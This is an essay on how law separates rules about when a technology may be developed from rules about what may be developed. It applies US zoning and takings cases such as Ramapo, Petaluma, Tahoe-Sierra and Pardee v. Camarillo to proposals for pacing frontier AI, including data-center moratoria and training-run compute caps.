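# Regulating the timing of technological development separately from its permitted content

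## How does regulating when a technology is developed differ from regulating what is developed?

A government can regulate what technology people may develop, or when and how fast they may develop it. American courts have considered this distinction mostly in housing disputes. For example, one town might allow only 400 new homes a year, while another forbids apartment blocks. A builder who wants to put up an apartment block may have to wait years in the first town but can eventually build it, whereas the second town would refuse it however long the builder waited.

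A *timing rule* limits when or how fast people may develop something but leaves it permitted in the end, while a *content rule* fixes what people may develop whatever the date. Land-use law has examples of both. In 1981 voters in Camarillo, California, adopted a timing rule for new homes, a limit that settled at 400 a year. A builder challenged it in *Pardee Construction Co. v. City of Camarillo* (1984), the case that bears most directly on the subject. In *Village of Belle Terre v. Boraas* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a content rule in a Long Island village of about 220 homes, which allowed one-family houses and kept out boarding houses, fraternity houses and multiple-dwelling buildings.

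The distinction now matters for artificial intelligence because the heads of leading AI companies have started asking for limits on pace. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on September 12, 2026, within nine hours, the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development of their models. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), asked in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for legislation that would include speed limits.

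No court or legal scholar appears to have applied the housing cases to AI before, so the comparison has only its own reasoning to support it.

### Who may make such rules

When a town makes either kind of rule, it draws on the *police power*, which has little to do with policing. The reference entry *Police Power* (2006) defines it as a state government's inherent and general authority to make laws that protect the health, safety and welfare of its citizens. Because this authority is inherent, a state needs no clause in the U.S. Constitution to authorize a zoning law, but the law must not violate the Constitution's prohibitions, such as those in the Bill of Rights. States pass much of this authority down to cities and counties, which is how a village of 220 homes could regulate boarding houses. The power is broad. In *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty Co.* (1926), the U.S. Supreme Court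 accepted that it generally supports keeping apartment houses out of districts of detached homes.

Congress has no such general authority. The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states, or to the people, the powers that the Constitution neither gives to the federal government nor denies to the states. A federal law therefore has to rest on a power the Constitution lists, such as the power to regulate interstate commerce or to tax and spend.

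The Constitution Annotated's *Tenth Amendment* (2022) shows that the amendment's limits on Congress have changed a great deal. In 1918 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on moving the products of child labor across state lines because it considered the matter purely local, but it overruled that decision in 1941. Even in the strict period, a unanimous Court upheld a wartime prohibition on distilled spirits. Justice Brandeis conceded that the United States lacks the police power, but he reasoned that when it uses a power it does have, nobody can object merely because the effects resemble those of a state's police regulation.

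A state and Congress could pass the same limit on AI but would have to justify it differently. A state legislature need only say that slower development protects public safety, provided that the law does not conflict with another part of the Constitution, such as the commerce clause, which also restrains states. Congress would have to connect its limit to a power listed in the Constitution. The commerce power seems the easiest to use, since AI companies sell to customers in every state. A treaty might also give Congress the authority it needs. The Supreme Court once upheld a federal ban on killing migratory birds that carried out a treaty with Great Britain, and it rejected the Tenth Amendment objection. But Congress could not order the states to run the program, which the Court has held since 1992 that the Tenth Amendment forbids. A federal limit on AI would therefore need federal enforcers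 or states that volunteered.

### The forms that each kind takes

A timing rule can be a moratorium, which temporarily halts an activity or the issuing of permits for it, or an annual quota like Camarillo's, which lets the activity continue at a fixed rate. A waiting period puts a fixed interval between one step and the next. Anthropic has adopted an experimental one for itself, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, the company will not use that model in research on making later models more capable. A required sequence sets the order of steps but no dates, as when a builder must finish the road before starting on the houses.

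Content rules also vary. A prohibition names what nobody may build. A list of permitted uses, like the Long Island village's, excludes everything not on it, including things no one had thought of when the council wrote it. The difference between a prohibition and a list of permitted uses is minor for houses but could be large for a new technology. A product standard permits the general type but rules out versions that fall short of a specification, as when a town allows houses but not houses with unsafe wiring.

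### The earliest lawful date

These names can mislead, because a council can call a permanent ban a moratorium. It is more reliable to ask of each rule when, at the earliest, the developer could lawfully go ahead. The working test that follows was made for this comparison, and no court uses it.

Take a project x, with a description precise enough to tell whether someone has carried it out. Hold the rules as they stand today, and assume that the developer does everything the rules ask that lies within its power. Let T(x) be the earliest date on which the developer may lawfully carry out x. With no restriction at all, T(x) is today. Otherwise:

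- A timing rule makes T(x) later than today, but finite.
- A content rule makes T(x) infinite.
- A *conditional rule* sets T(x) to the date of some event, such as proof of safety, and the event may never happen.

Suppose a town has a quota of Q homes a year and issues permits in order of application. If M homes are already in line and x is a development of n homes, the last permit for x arrives after about (M + n)/Q years. With a quota of 400, a line of 3,000 homes and a project of 1,000, that is ten years. Such a delay might ruin the builder, who pays interest on the land while waiting, but T(x) leaves that out because the test classifies restrictions by kind and does not measure how much harm they do.

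If the town gives each year's permits to the best-designed projects instead of the oldest applications, the quota no longer guarantees every project a date, because a mediocre project can lose every year. That project may still have a date if the ordinance expires, since the limit then ends for everybody and T(x) can be no later than the expiry date.

Conditional rules are harder to classify as delays or prohibitions. "No new houses until the sewage plant has spare capacity" might mean two years if the city has already hired a contractor to enlarge the plant, or never if the city has no money for one. Some conditions proposed for AI are less familiar. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 2026 essay by company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. As Business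 Standard summarized the proposal, developers would need safeguards in place before their systems crossed each successive threshold. Such a rule would delay development by a month if engineers could produce the safeguards in that time, but it would be a ban if no one could ever produce them. Nobody can tell which it will be on the day the rule takes effect, so conditional rules should have their own category.

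T(x) also depends on the date the rules are read, because a council may later repeal its apartment ban or extend a moratorium for the fifth time. The test covers only the law in force on that date, and its result is not a forecast.

T(x), the earliest date x is allowed, also depends on how x is described. Under an apartment ban, T(x) is infinite for "a forty-unit block on this lot" but is today for "housing on this lot". A builder who only wanted to sell some homes loses money under the ban, while a charity that wanted to house forty families on half an acre loses its whole project. With buildings, people can usually agree on which description counts.

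### What a promise covers

A *commitment* here is a promise by or to a government about development, whether in a contract, a court settlement, a statute, a treaty or a voluntary pledge. These differ mainly in who can enforce them. A contract binds its parties, and courts enforce it. In a court settlement, the parties negotiate the terms, a judge enters them as a judgment, and later courts interpret them much as they would a contract. A statute can contain a promise, though the legislature can usually repeal it. A treaty binds states to one another.

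Reputation is mainly what enforces a voluntary pledge, and a company may decline to make even that commitment. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic has postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, but that Amodei presents such measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Suppose a city promises a builder that it may build 1,000 homes on a piece of land. In the terms of the test, the city has promised that T(x) is finite, but not that it is today or next year, so a ten-year wait under a quota would not break the promise. To protect the date, the builder also needs a promise that it may build at whatever rate and in whatever order it likes. A contract term to that effect is a *timing clause*.

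Agreements about what can be built may leave out the rate of development partly because the parties settle only what they are disputing. The city of Camarillo and a builder had fought over what the builder could put on the land and how densely, and neither the development plan nor the court settlement mentioned a rate. Agreeing to a schedule is also risky for both sides. A builder who promises to build at a certain speed is still bound by that promise if the housing market declines, and a city that promises to allow that speed must have the schools and sewers ready.

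A builder will object that permission without a date is worth very little, and that "you may build" means within a reasonable time. This reading is plausible, since courts often supply a reasonable time when a contract doesn't mention one. In *Pardee Construction Co. v. City of Camarillo*, the California Supreme Court split five to two on whether the city's promise left it free to apply its quota to the builder.

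### Training runs, FLOP and caps

The nearest thing in AI to a building project is a *training run*, the computation that produces an AI model or substantially modifies one. A model is at bottom a very large collection of numbers. Training begins with numbers that do nothing useful and adjusts them over and over, so that the model's output on a mass of examples comes closer to what its developers want. Every adjustment takes arithmetic. Engineers measure the size of a run by counting the operations, and one operation is a *FLOP*, short for floating-point operation. (Chip makers use the near-identical "FLOPS" for operations per second, which is a speed. The size of a training run is a total.)

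A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest capability of its day, so which models qualify changes as better ones arrive. Developers rarely publish the FLOP totals of their newest models, so their scale has to be estimated. A high-end AI chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 100,000 of them ran for 100 days at 40 percent of their top speed, the training run would total about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. All eight billion people alive, each doing one sum a second without stopping, would need about 1.4 billion years to match it. Frontier training runs in 2026 are plausibly of that order or larger.

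*Pacing* means deliberately slowing the rate at which frontier models gain capability. Its proponents tend to insist that it is not a stop. Amodei (2026), for example, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing does not mean halting model training. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the U.S. government to support work on the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask it to impose one.

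One possible tool is a *training-run cap*, a legal maximum on the FLOP that a developer may use in one training run. Diario TI reports that Amodei would rather tie limits to capability thresholds, levels of measured ability at which a rule begins to apply. But a cap is convenient for trying out the test because it is a single number.

Suppose the cap is 10²⁶ FLOP and x is the run of 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP from the calculation above. If the cap never changes, T(x) is infinite, and the law bans runs of that size outright, just as the Long Island village banned boarding houses. If the cap doubles every year, it reaches 2 × 10²⁶ after one year and 4 × 10²⁶ after two, so T(x) is two years away. If the law raises the cap only when a regulator is satisfied that larger runs are safe, T(x) is the day that happens, if it ever does.

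## When may a government delay development that it has not forbidden?

Early American zoning laws regulated what people could build and where, but rarely when. New York's Town Law let towns regulate the height of buildings, the density of population and the use of land, but it did not mention timing. When the town of New Castle stopped issuing building permits with no apparent aim except to control growth, a New York court struck down the measure. The court held that the statute did not authorize towns to regulate the rate of growth directly.

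New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, took a different view in *Golden v. Planning Board of Ramapo* (1972). According to Planetizen's *Whatever Happened To Ramapo?* (2003), this was the first time a U.S. town won legal approval to control its own growth.

### Eighteen years in Ramapo

Ramapo, in Rockland County, was gaining about 1,000 homes a year in its unincorporated areas. It had a master plan, a six-year budget for public works and a program of further works for the following 12 years. In 1969 it amended its zoning ordinance to stop developers from subdividing land for housing until enough public works were in place around it.

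A developer now needed a special permit, which required 15 points. The town awarded points based on how good the facilities available to the site were in five categories: sewers, drainage, parks and schools, roads, and firehouses. The town did not rezone any land, but the owner of a field zoned for houses had to wait to build if it had no sewer and no firehouse nearby.

Some rules shortened the wait or reduced its burden on owners. The town counted works it had scheduled for completion within a year as if they already existed. A developer could also earn points early by building the missing facilities at its own expense. While they waited, owners could apply for a lower tax assessment and still build an individual house. Every project was to receive its permit no later than the last year of the 18-year program, whatever its score.

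Without that last provision, the ordinance would have been a conditional rule and not a timing rule.

Five of the seven judges upheld it. The landowners first argued that New York towns have only the zoning powers that the legislature gives them, and the majority conceded that no statute mentioned timing. But the legislature had told towns to zone so as to avoid undue concentration of population and to help provide sewers, schools and parks, and the majority thought this instruction included a power to direct growth for those purposes. Planning boards could already refuse a subdivision that lacked roads or drainage. The majority thought it made no difference that in Ramapo the town would build most of these things instead of the developer, since either way "subdivision rights are conditioned, not denied."

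The landowners also argued that a delay of up to 18 years amounted to confiscation. The court agreed that if a rule permanently stops an owner from using land for any reasonable purpose, the government has taken the land. It treated a temporary rule differently, provided that the owner could expect to put the property to profitable use within a reasonable time. The judges admitted that the restrictions were substantial in duration, but accepted them because the delay had a definite maximum, the town had committed itself to the works, many sites might qualify much sooner, and the land would probably be worth more once the services arrived.

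The town's commitment was the weak point, because nobody could hold Ramapo to its schedule. If the sewers came late, an owner who had already waited might have to keep waiting. The majority acknowledged this risk but would not strike down the ordinance over a default that had not happened. If the town fell behind, the owners could return to court.

Judge Breitel dissented, joined by Judge Jasen. He cited the New Castle ruling and said that the legislature had never given towns a power this large. Other proposals for delaying development included safeguards, such as limits of three to five years, review by a regional or state agency, or compensation, but Ramapo's had none. He also doubted that the plan was realistic, writing that Americans had generally moved somewhere first and public services had followed.

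### Five hundred homes a year in Petaluma

Ramapo tied its delay to sewers and roads. Petaluma, a city about 40 miles north of San Francisco, wanted to grow more slowly partly to stay a small town. Commuters seeking cheaper houses had raised its population by almost 25 percent in little over two years. The city froze development in early 1971 to give its planners time to think. In 1972 it adopted a five-year plan that limited new housing to 500 units a year, about half as many as it had recently been permitting.

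The quota covered only projects of five units or more, so a single house or a four-unit apartment building was exempt. Builders of larger projects competed for permits by earning points for good architecture, for recreational facilities, for following the city's plans and for including homes that people with low or moderate incomes could afford. The city also aimed to divide the permits evenly between single-family houses and apartments.

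The plan therefore regulated more than timing. By making permits scarce, the city could influence what builders proposed without forbidding anything.

The builders won at first in *Construction Ind. Ass'n of Sonoma Cty. v. City of Petaluma* (1974). Judge Burke of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that parts of the plan violated the constitutional right to travel because they tended to limit the natural growth of the population. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed him in *Construction Industry Association of Sonoma County v. the City of Petaluma* (1975).

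The appeals court did not decide whether the plan violated anyone's right to travel. That right, if it applied at all, belonged to the people who could not move to Petaluma, and none of them had sued. The builders had lost business, but they could not sue over other people's right to travel.

They could still claim that the plan was arbitrary and so denied them due process. On that claim, the judges asked only whether the plan was rationally related to a legitimate public interest, and they found that it was. Resources' *State and Local Land Use* quoted the central passage, which held that the concept of public welfare was broad enough to cover a city's wish "to grow at an orderly and deliberate pace."

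The Ninth Circuit judges relied heavily on *Village of Belle Terre v. Boraas*, in which the Supreme Court had upheld a Long Island village's rule allowing only one-family houses. The judges considered that rule much more restrictive than Petaluma's. If a government may ban apartment houses permanently, it may presumably also delay them, and the same reasoning usually lets it delay any development that it could have forbidden for the same purpose. In February 1976 the Supreme Court declined to review the Ninth Circuit's decision.

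### The people who would have moved in

A housing quota may do the most harm to people who have not yet moved to the town. They own no land there and cannot vote there, and they pay more for housing or live farther away when towns build less.

Experts at the Petaluma trial testified, without dispute, that if towns throughout the San Francisco region adopted Petaluma's limit, the region would build about 105,000 fewer homes than it needed between 1970 and 1980, a shortfall of one quarter. They said housing quality and choice would decline for households earning $14,000 a year or less. In Petaluma itself, however, the evidence showed that the plan increased the supply of apartments and low-income homes, which builders had rarely put up before.

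This is a problem for a court, which considers only one town at a time. Each quota may do little damage while many together do a great deal, and other towns did copy Petaluma. The Los Angeles Times' *Petaluma Doing ‘Just Fine’ After 17 Years of Controls* named Livermore, California, and Boulder, Colorado, among those that borrowed its approach in the 1970s. As the headline suggests, Petaluma's growth controls long outlasted the original five years. Academics told the newspaper that prices had risen steeply after the controls began. By 1988, though, experts found it hard to say whether any effect remained, because almost every community in the area had some kind of controls, leaving little to compare Petaluma with.

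Judges have answered the objection in different ways. The New York Court of Appeals took it seriously, finding "something inherently suspect" in a scheme that restricts where people can live until some future date, and saying that it would not tolerate exclusion under any guise. But the court accepted Ramapo's plan because the town meant to absorb more people eventually and had provided for low- and moderate-income housing on a large scale. It contrasted the plan's temporary restrictions with the permanent ones imposed by large minimum lot sizes, which Pennsylvania's highest court had recently struck down.

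The Ninth Circuit was less troubled, observing that practically all zoning excludes something, and it declined to second-guess the city's choice. The California Supreme Court considered a harsher measure in *Associated Home Builders of the Greater Eastbay, Inc. v. City of Livermore*. Livermore's voters had barred all new residential permits until the city's schools, sewage plants and water supply met certain standards. The court still rejected the claim that this conditional ban unconstitutionally kept newcomers out.

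None of these answers is really an objection to the economics. The judges mostly thought that elected bodies should weigh the cost to outsiders. That is a reasonable view of a court's job, but a town council is accountable only to current residents. The majority and the dissent in Ramapo both thought that regional or state planning would deal with the problem better.

### Whether the owner gets paid

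A government may have the power to delay a project and still owe the owner money for the delay. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. Seizing land is a taking, and a regulation can be one too if it goes far enough. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a regulation is automatically a taking if it deprives land of all economically beneficial use. Lucas had paid $975,000 for two residential lots, which a new statute then made worthless. The trial court awarded him more than $1.2 million.

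Owners who face a temporary restriction can cite *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church of Glendale v. County of Los Angeles* (1987), in which the Supreme Court held that once a regulation has taken all use of a property, the government must pay for the time it was in effect, even if the regulation is later repealed. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito 2026), a survey of moratorium law and practice, explains that this alarmed planners because routine planning pauses could bankrupt a town if every moratorium that temporarily wiped out the value of building on a site were a taking.

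But the Court had not held that every such moratorium was a taking. It had only assumed that the church had lost all use of its land, and the California courts found no taking when the case returned to them. The justices had also declined to rule on normal delays in obtaining permits, and they had left open the possibility that safety regulations might not require compensation.

Fifteen years later, in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court reached the question it had left open. Lake Tahoe, on the California-Nevada border, is famously clear because it has historically had too few nutrients to feed much algae. Building around the lake was changing that, because rain running off the new roofs and driveways carried more nutrients into the water. Between 1981 and 1984, the regional planning agency imposed two moratoria on building,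 totaling 32 months, while it worked out a plan. About 400 owners of vacant lots sued, along with an association of about 2,000 property owners.

The owners argued that *Lucas* covered them because they had lost all use of their land for 32 months. The Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Stevens replied that ownership extends through time as well as space. The lots would recover their value as soon as the ban ended. If the 32 months were treated as a separate piece of property, that piece would have lost all its use, but the same would be true of any other delay, including the ordinary wait for a building permit.

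Stevens also reasoned that if governments had to pay for every delay, planners would rush their work or give up moratoria, and owners would hurry to build before the new rules took effect.

The Court held that a moratorium can be a taking that requires compensation, but is not automatically one. Judges have to weigh three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978): the owner's financial loss, how far the rule upsets expectations on which the owner had invested, and the kind of government action involved. Stevens wrote that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism," but length alone does not decide the case. CP&DR described the three-factor test as one that virtually always favors governments.

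The Court never weighed the Tahoe moratoria under the three factors, so its decision did not approve a 32-month freeze. The owners had dropped that claim on appeal and argued only that they were automatically owed compensation. The trial judge had weighed the factors and found for the agency, partly because people who bought lots around the lake held them for an average of 25 years before building.

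Chief Justice Rehnquist thought the distinction between temporary and permanent bans was too weak to justify the majority's reliance on it. Counting a court injunction that followed the moratoria, he calculated that the freeze had lasted almost six years, whereas the "permanent" ban in *Lucas* had lasted less than two. He pointed out that the government would have had to pay if it had taken a lease on the lots for that long. The Institute for Justice (2002), a law firm that supports property rights, similarly complained that officials could now block homes through procedural maneuvers.

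Rehnquist's numbers are less damaging if a court reads the law as it stood on the day of the challenge. At the time of the *Lucas* trial, the statute had no end date, so there was no future date on which building a house would become lawful. The Tahoe ban was conditional because it was to end when the agency adopted its plan, though the government could meet that condition itself.

The agency missed its deadline and replaced the first moratorium with a second. The owners asked the Court to consider whether such "rolling moratoria" could amount to a taking, but the justices did not agree to hear that question.

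### What judges look for

A local government first needs authority to impose a delay. Bommarito found two states, Pennsylvania and Virginia, that prohibit local moratoria altogether. Elsewhere, the delay needs a legitimate purpose, a test that is easy to pass. Acceptable purposes include studying whether the sewers can cope and updating an old zoning code.

Several state legislatures have limited how long a moratorium may last, which the Supreme Court declined to do. California allows an urgent moratorium of 45 days, which the local government can extend to two years in total. Utah allows six months at first, and Washington allows six months, or a year if the government has a work plan. According to Bommarito, courts most often uphold a term of six months to a year where no statute sets a limit.

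Judges care at least as much about what officials do during a delay as about how long it lasts. In *Almquist v. Town of Marshan* (1976), the Minnesota Supreme Court required a town to proceed promptly with its study and then adopt new rules quickly. Bommarito reports that every court to consider a moratorium during which the government did none of the promised work has rejected it. This helps explain how Ramapo's 18-year delay could survive when a much shorter freeze might not. Ramapo had a schedule of public works to justify its delay, while a council that orders a one-year pause and hires nobody to study anything has little evidence that it needs the time.

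The delay must also apply evenly. If a county approves one company's project on standard terms, then imposes a moratorium as soon as a second company applies for a similar one, the second company may have a claim that the county denied it equal protection of the laws. Stevens considered the Tahoe moratoria less likely to be unfair in this way because they covered so many owners at once.

Builder's *Moratoria Misstep* printed the home builders' association's reading of the Tahoe decision, which began with the point that governments should not single out a landowner. The association also concluded that moratoria should be a last resort, which goes further than the Court did. In a passage that *Land Use Moratoria* reproduces, Justice Stevens reported a consensus among planners that moratoria are "an essential tool of successful development."

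### The data-center moratoria

Local governments are now using this power to delay the data centers that house AI. In July 2025 DeKalb County, Georgia, imposed a 100-day moratorium on data centers after a developer proposed a campus on about 95 acres. The county commissioners cited diesel fumes, water demand, stormwater, noise and the risk of higher electricity rates. They have since extended the moratorium several times.

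Bommarito counted 222 moratoria on data centers, energy projects and related infrastructure in 30 states up to April 2026, about 207 of them covering data centers. The total includes some measures that were only proposed, so fewer were in force. Of the moratoria with a recorded date, 59 came in 2025 and 130 in the first four months of 2026. Ohio had 35, Michigan 34 and Georgia 24. New ones were appearing almost weekly, so these figures go out of date quickly.

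Pauses are typically short. Among 154 texts that stated a length in numbers, the median was 365 days, though the longest ran for ten years and some other texts set no end date. Mason, Michigan, came close to the textbook use of a moratorium when it adopted one for 90 days and lifted it after less than five weeks because it had already created a new zoning district.

Many of the others look vulnerable in court. In a larger set of 348 texts, Bommarito found that about 36 percent contained no explicit statement that the government intended to study anything. About 59 percent did not define what they were pausing, and 77 percent had no exemptions, even for developers who might already have acquired a right to build.

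A government that lacks the power to delay development may restrict it permanently instead. Loudoun County, Virginia, the largest data-center market in the world, concluded that it could not lawfully impose a temporary blanket moratorium. It replaced the automatic right to build data centers with a permanent requirement for case-by-case approval.

Some states have imposed moratoria, while others have limited their use. In 2022, New York imposed a two-year moratorium on new cryptocurrency mines that run on fossil fuels, the first statewide measure of its kind. West Virginia barred its cities and counties from imposing moratoria on data centers in 2025. A bill introduced in Georgia in 2026 would halt construction of new data centers across the state for a set period. A utility can have much the same effect without any zoning power, because a data center cannot operate without electricity. AEP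 Ohio refused new requests to connect very large users to the grid from 2023 until 2025.

All of these measures delay buildings, and none of them limits the training of a model. The moratorium in DeKalb County pushes back the earliest lawful date for a data center there, but a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP may still lawfully start today, because the developer can use an existing data center or build one in another county. Enough local pauses could slow training by making computing scarcer. One estimate that Bommarito cites put the value of blocked or delayed projects at $64 billion in early 2025, while announced spending on data centers exceeded $1 trillion. The two figures cover different periods, but they suggest that local pauses had not yet held back much of that spending.

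A town that froze data centers to slow AI might also lose in court. The New York Court of Appeals warned in the Ramapo case that a town may use zoning only for the purposes in the zoning statute, not to exercise its police powers in general. Those purposes include addressing overloaded sewers and crowded roads, but it would be much harder to justify limiting the capability of a model used all over the world under them.

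## Does a promise about what may be built also settle when it may be built?

Unlike the landowners who fought the delays in Ramapo and around Lake Tahoe, Pardee Construction Company had a promise that it could build, in the form of a court judgment.

According to the opinion in *Pardee Construction Co. v. City of Camarillo*, Pardee bought about 1,150 acres next to the city in the spring of 1970. That fall Camarillo approved the company's master plan, annexed the land and zoned it to match. The plan set out the number of homes, the acreage for each type of use, and the locations of parks, schools, shops and industry. Pardee called it a proposal for "orderly and phased development," but it set no schedule or rate of building.

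By the spring of 1973 the city had approved 325 lots on 71 acres, and construction had begun. That summer the city adopted ordinances in which it contemplated a new limit of one home per five acres. The lots it had just approved averaged about 23 per five acres. Pardee sued in 1974 to keep the zoning the city had promised. It also complained that officials kept attaching new conditions to permits, such as bigger lots, more landscaping and contributions to road improvements.

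The two sides settled that July, and both gave ground. Pardee accepted larger minimum lots, for instance, and the city let it turn some park parcels over to commercial recreation. The court entered the terms as a consent judgment. The later argument was mostly about four of its paragraphs:

- Paragraph 6 gave Pardee a *vested right* to develop the whole property in the manner of the master plan, meaning a right to finish the project under the rules it had relied on. The city could not adopt "zoning or permanent land use regulation" for the property that was inconsistent with the plan.
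- Paragraph 17 required the city to issue every necessary permit once Pardee had requested it and complied with "all legal requirements."
- Under paragraph 18, the city could do nothing inconsistent with the spirit and intent of the settlement.
- Paragraph 19 reserved the city's police power. The city could still pass ordinances that covered all builders, as long as they were not inconsistent with the judgment. After 15 years it could also rezone the land if the public interest required.

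No paragraph mentioned a rate of building.

Camarillo kept growing, and construction peaked in the late 1970s at 1,400 homes a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Building Limit in Camarillo Seen as Test Case for Cities*. In June 1981 voters passed an initiative to slow growth, which four of the five council members opposed. It allowed 700 new homes that year and 400 a year from 1982 through 1995, and the council could vary the number by 10 percent. *Building Industry Assn. v. City of Camarillo* (1986) describes the exemptions, which included buildings of up to four units and subsidized housing for poorer and older residents.

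Everyone else had to compete for the year's permits. An evaluation board scored each project, and the council then divided the homes among the developers. A project that scored below a set minimum got none.

A month after the vote, Pardee asked the court that had entered the 1974 judgment to stop the city from applying the quota to its land. It challenged the quota's validity only in a separate suit, which it later dismissed. The city replied that the quota affected only timing. Its planning director added that Pardee had never before claimed that the judgment barred the city from controlling the rate of growth. The trial court sided with the city without writing an opinion, and Pardee appealed.

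### Why the majority sided with the city

In December 1984 five of the seven justices of the California Supreme Court affirmed the trial court's order. Justice Kaus, writing for them, first reasoned that a consent judgment is much like a contract, so it binds the parties only on the matters they agreed to settle. These parties had disputed density and permit conditions, and had settled nothing about the rate of building.

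That left a gap, which Kaus filled with California's general rule that a developer must comply with the laws in force when it receives a building permit, including those passed after it started planning. The parties could have agreed to set this rule aside. Instead, they had made Pardee's permits depend on compliance with "all legal requirements," which suggested to Kaus that the rule still applied.

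Kaus then turned to paragraph 19, which let the city pass a new ordinance if it covered all builders and was not inconsistent with the judgment. The quota applied to everyone. It left the zoning and the master plan unchanged, and on its face it did not deprive Pardee of the right to build any of the homes in the plan. He therefore found no inconsistency.

Pardee objected that it might lose the contest for permits every year, because the board would judge features of the project that the city had already approved. Kaus answered that the other builders would have to compete with Pardee too, and that the judgment had not given the company "a monopoly on development in Camarillo."

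### Why Mosk thought the city had broken its promise

Justice Mosk dissented, joined by Chief Justice Bird. He thought the quota was about much more than timing. The ordinance's statement of purpose supported his view, because in it Camarillo claimed power over the "rate, distribution, quality and economic level" of new building.

The city would exercise that control through the points contest. Builders earned points for the capacity of their water, sewer and drainage systems, for the size, height, color and location of their buildings, and for open space. They also scored higher if firefighters could serve the new homes without another station. If a project fell short of the minimum, its builder could go without a permit until 1995, while the cost of labor and materials rose every year. Mosk thought it naive to call that "only a matter of timing."

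Mosk also read the judgment more broadly than Kaus, who had looked to the original lawsuit to see what the parties were settling. Mosk replied that a settlement binds the parties on every subject it covers, whether or not the lawsuit raised it. Paragraph 17 dealt with permits of all kinds and paragraph 18 protected the spirit of the deal, and neither was limited to zoning. In his view, the parties had meant to stop the city from interfering significantly with the project. He concluded that paragraph 19 did not protect an ordinance that could deny Pardee every permit, because such an ordinance was inconsistent with a judgment that required the city to issue permits on request.

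Finally, Mosk argued that Pardee had a vested right to finish because it had spent more than $13.5 million on improvements in reliance on the judgment, which he considered as good as a building permit.

This last argument is hard to reconcile with an opinion Mosk wrote for a unanimous court eight years earlier. In *Avco Community Developers, Inc. v. South Coast Regional Com* (1976), a company was building a planned community in Orange County. It had spent over $2 million on one 74-acre tract and owed another $740,000 for streets, storm drains, utilities and similar work. But it had no building permit when a new coastal protection law took effect in February 1973, partly because the county would not issue one until the grading was finished. The company said the delay was costing it $7,113.46 a day.

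Mosk held that the developer had no vested right to build and needed the coastal commission's permission like everyone else. A government that zones land or approves the groundwork has not promised that the owner may put up particular buildings there. He worried that if laying out a subdivision froze the zoning, an owner could leave the lots empty for decades and then build under rules that no longer applied to anyone else.

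*Avco* left open whether some other document, as specific as a building permit, might create a vested right. Mosk could argue that the Camarillo judgment was such a document. But he had stressed in 1976 that the county never approved any identifiable buildings, and Kaus pointed out that Pardee's master plan showed no identifiable buildings either.

Pardee was still in a stronger position than Avco, because Camarillo had put the words "vested right" in writing. But that right was to develop in the manner set out in the master plan, and the plan had no timetable.

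### Which reading fits the text better

It helps to take the annual limit and the points contest separately, which neither opinion really does.

The majority has the stronger argument on the annual limit. Paragraph 6 barred "zoning or permanent land use regulation," and a quota due to expire in 1995 was arguably neither. Kaus quoted the word "permanent" but left it out when he summarized the promise, even though it helped his side. Mosk wrote that Pardee was entitled to permits upon request, omitting paragraph 17's other condition, compliance with all legal requirements. The parties could have specified the requirements of 1974 if they had meant only those.

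The points contest is much harder to defend. When Pardee objected that it might get no permits at all, Kaus relied on the city's reserved police power. But paragraph 19 reserved only the power to pass ordinances consistent with the judgment, so it cannot be what makes an ordinance consistent. The fact that the contest covered every builder doesn't help much either, because a citywide minimum of five acres per home would also have covered every builder and would plainly have broken the promise.

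Paragraph 15 of the judgment might also have helped Mosk, though he did not cite it. It barred the planning commission from reviewing or changing design criteria once the responsible city agency had approved them. The contest let a different board score many of the same things. That board could not order Pardee to change a building's height, but it could do nearly the same thing by refusing to let Pardee build until the score improved.

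Neither justice discussed the judgment's 15-year term. From July 1989 the city could rezone Pardee's land if the public interest required, but the quota ran to the end of 1995. A project that lost every contest for permits would still have been waiting more than six years after its protection ended. By then the city might lawfully have adopted the five-acre rule that Pardee had gone to court to stop. This is the best reason to think that a rule about timing may sometimes take away what a government has promised. But the term also shows that the parties knew how to write a date into the judgment, and they did not write one for Pardee's permits.

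A narrower ruling would have fitted the text better than either opinion. Pardee had argued only that it could be denied every permit, so the court could have let the city apply the annual limit and allowed Pardee to return to court if the scoring ever left it without permits. The New York Court of Appeals had left landowners in Ramapo that option in case the town fell behind with its sewers.

The fear looks somewhat exaggerated in hindsight, at least for builders as a group. The Los Angeles Times reported in early 1986 that the city received requests for about 1,000 homes a year, far more than it could grant. But in a slow market, developers had taken out permits for only 64 percent of the 2,000 homes the city had allotted since 1981, so the quota can't have held back the other 720.

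The quota's end date was less reliable. The Los Angeles Times' *CAMARILLO : City Extends Law Limiting Growth* reported that the council voted unanimously in 1995 to extend the quota until 2005.

### Four questions about a promise

Kaus's reasons can be turned into a general test fairly easily, though he did not offer them as one. The test is useful for promises unrelated to houses.

1. Was the promise silent on time? If the government had promised Pardee a rate of building, the quota would have been a breach and there would have been little left to argue about.
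2. Did the government reserve the power to regulate? Camarillo did so in writing. Without paragraph 19 the city could still have relied on the rule that builders follow the law in force when they get their permits, but its case would have been weaker.
3. Does the new rule apply to everyone in the same position? A quota on Pardee's land alone would have looked like an attempt to undo the settlement.
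4. Can the developer still build the promised thing? Under the annual limit, Pardee could. Under the five-acre rule, it could not have.

The last question is the hardest to answer, and it deserves the most weight because a government can do well on all the others and still destroy what it promised. If the promise expires, as Pardee's zoning protection did, the answer is no unless the developer can build before the expiry date.

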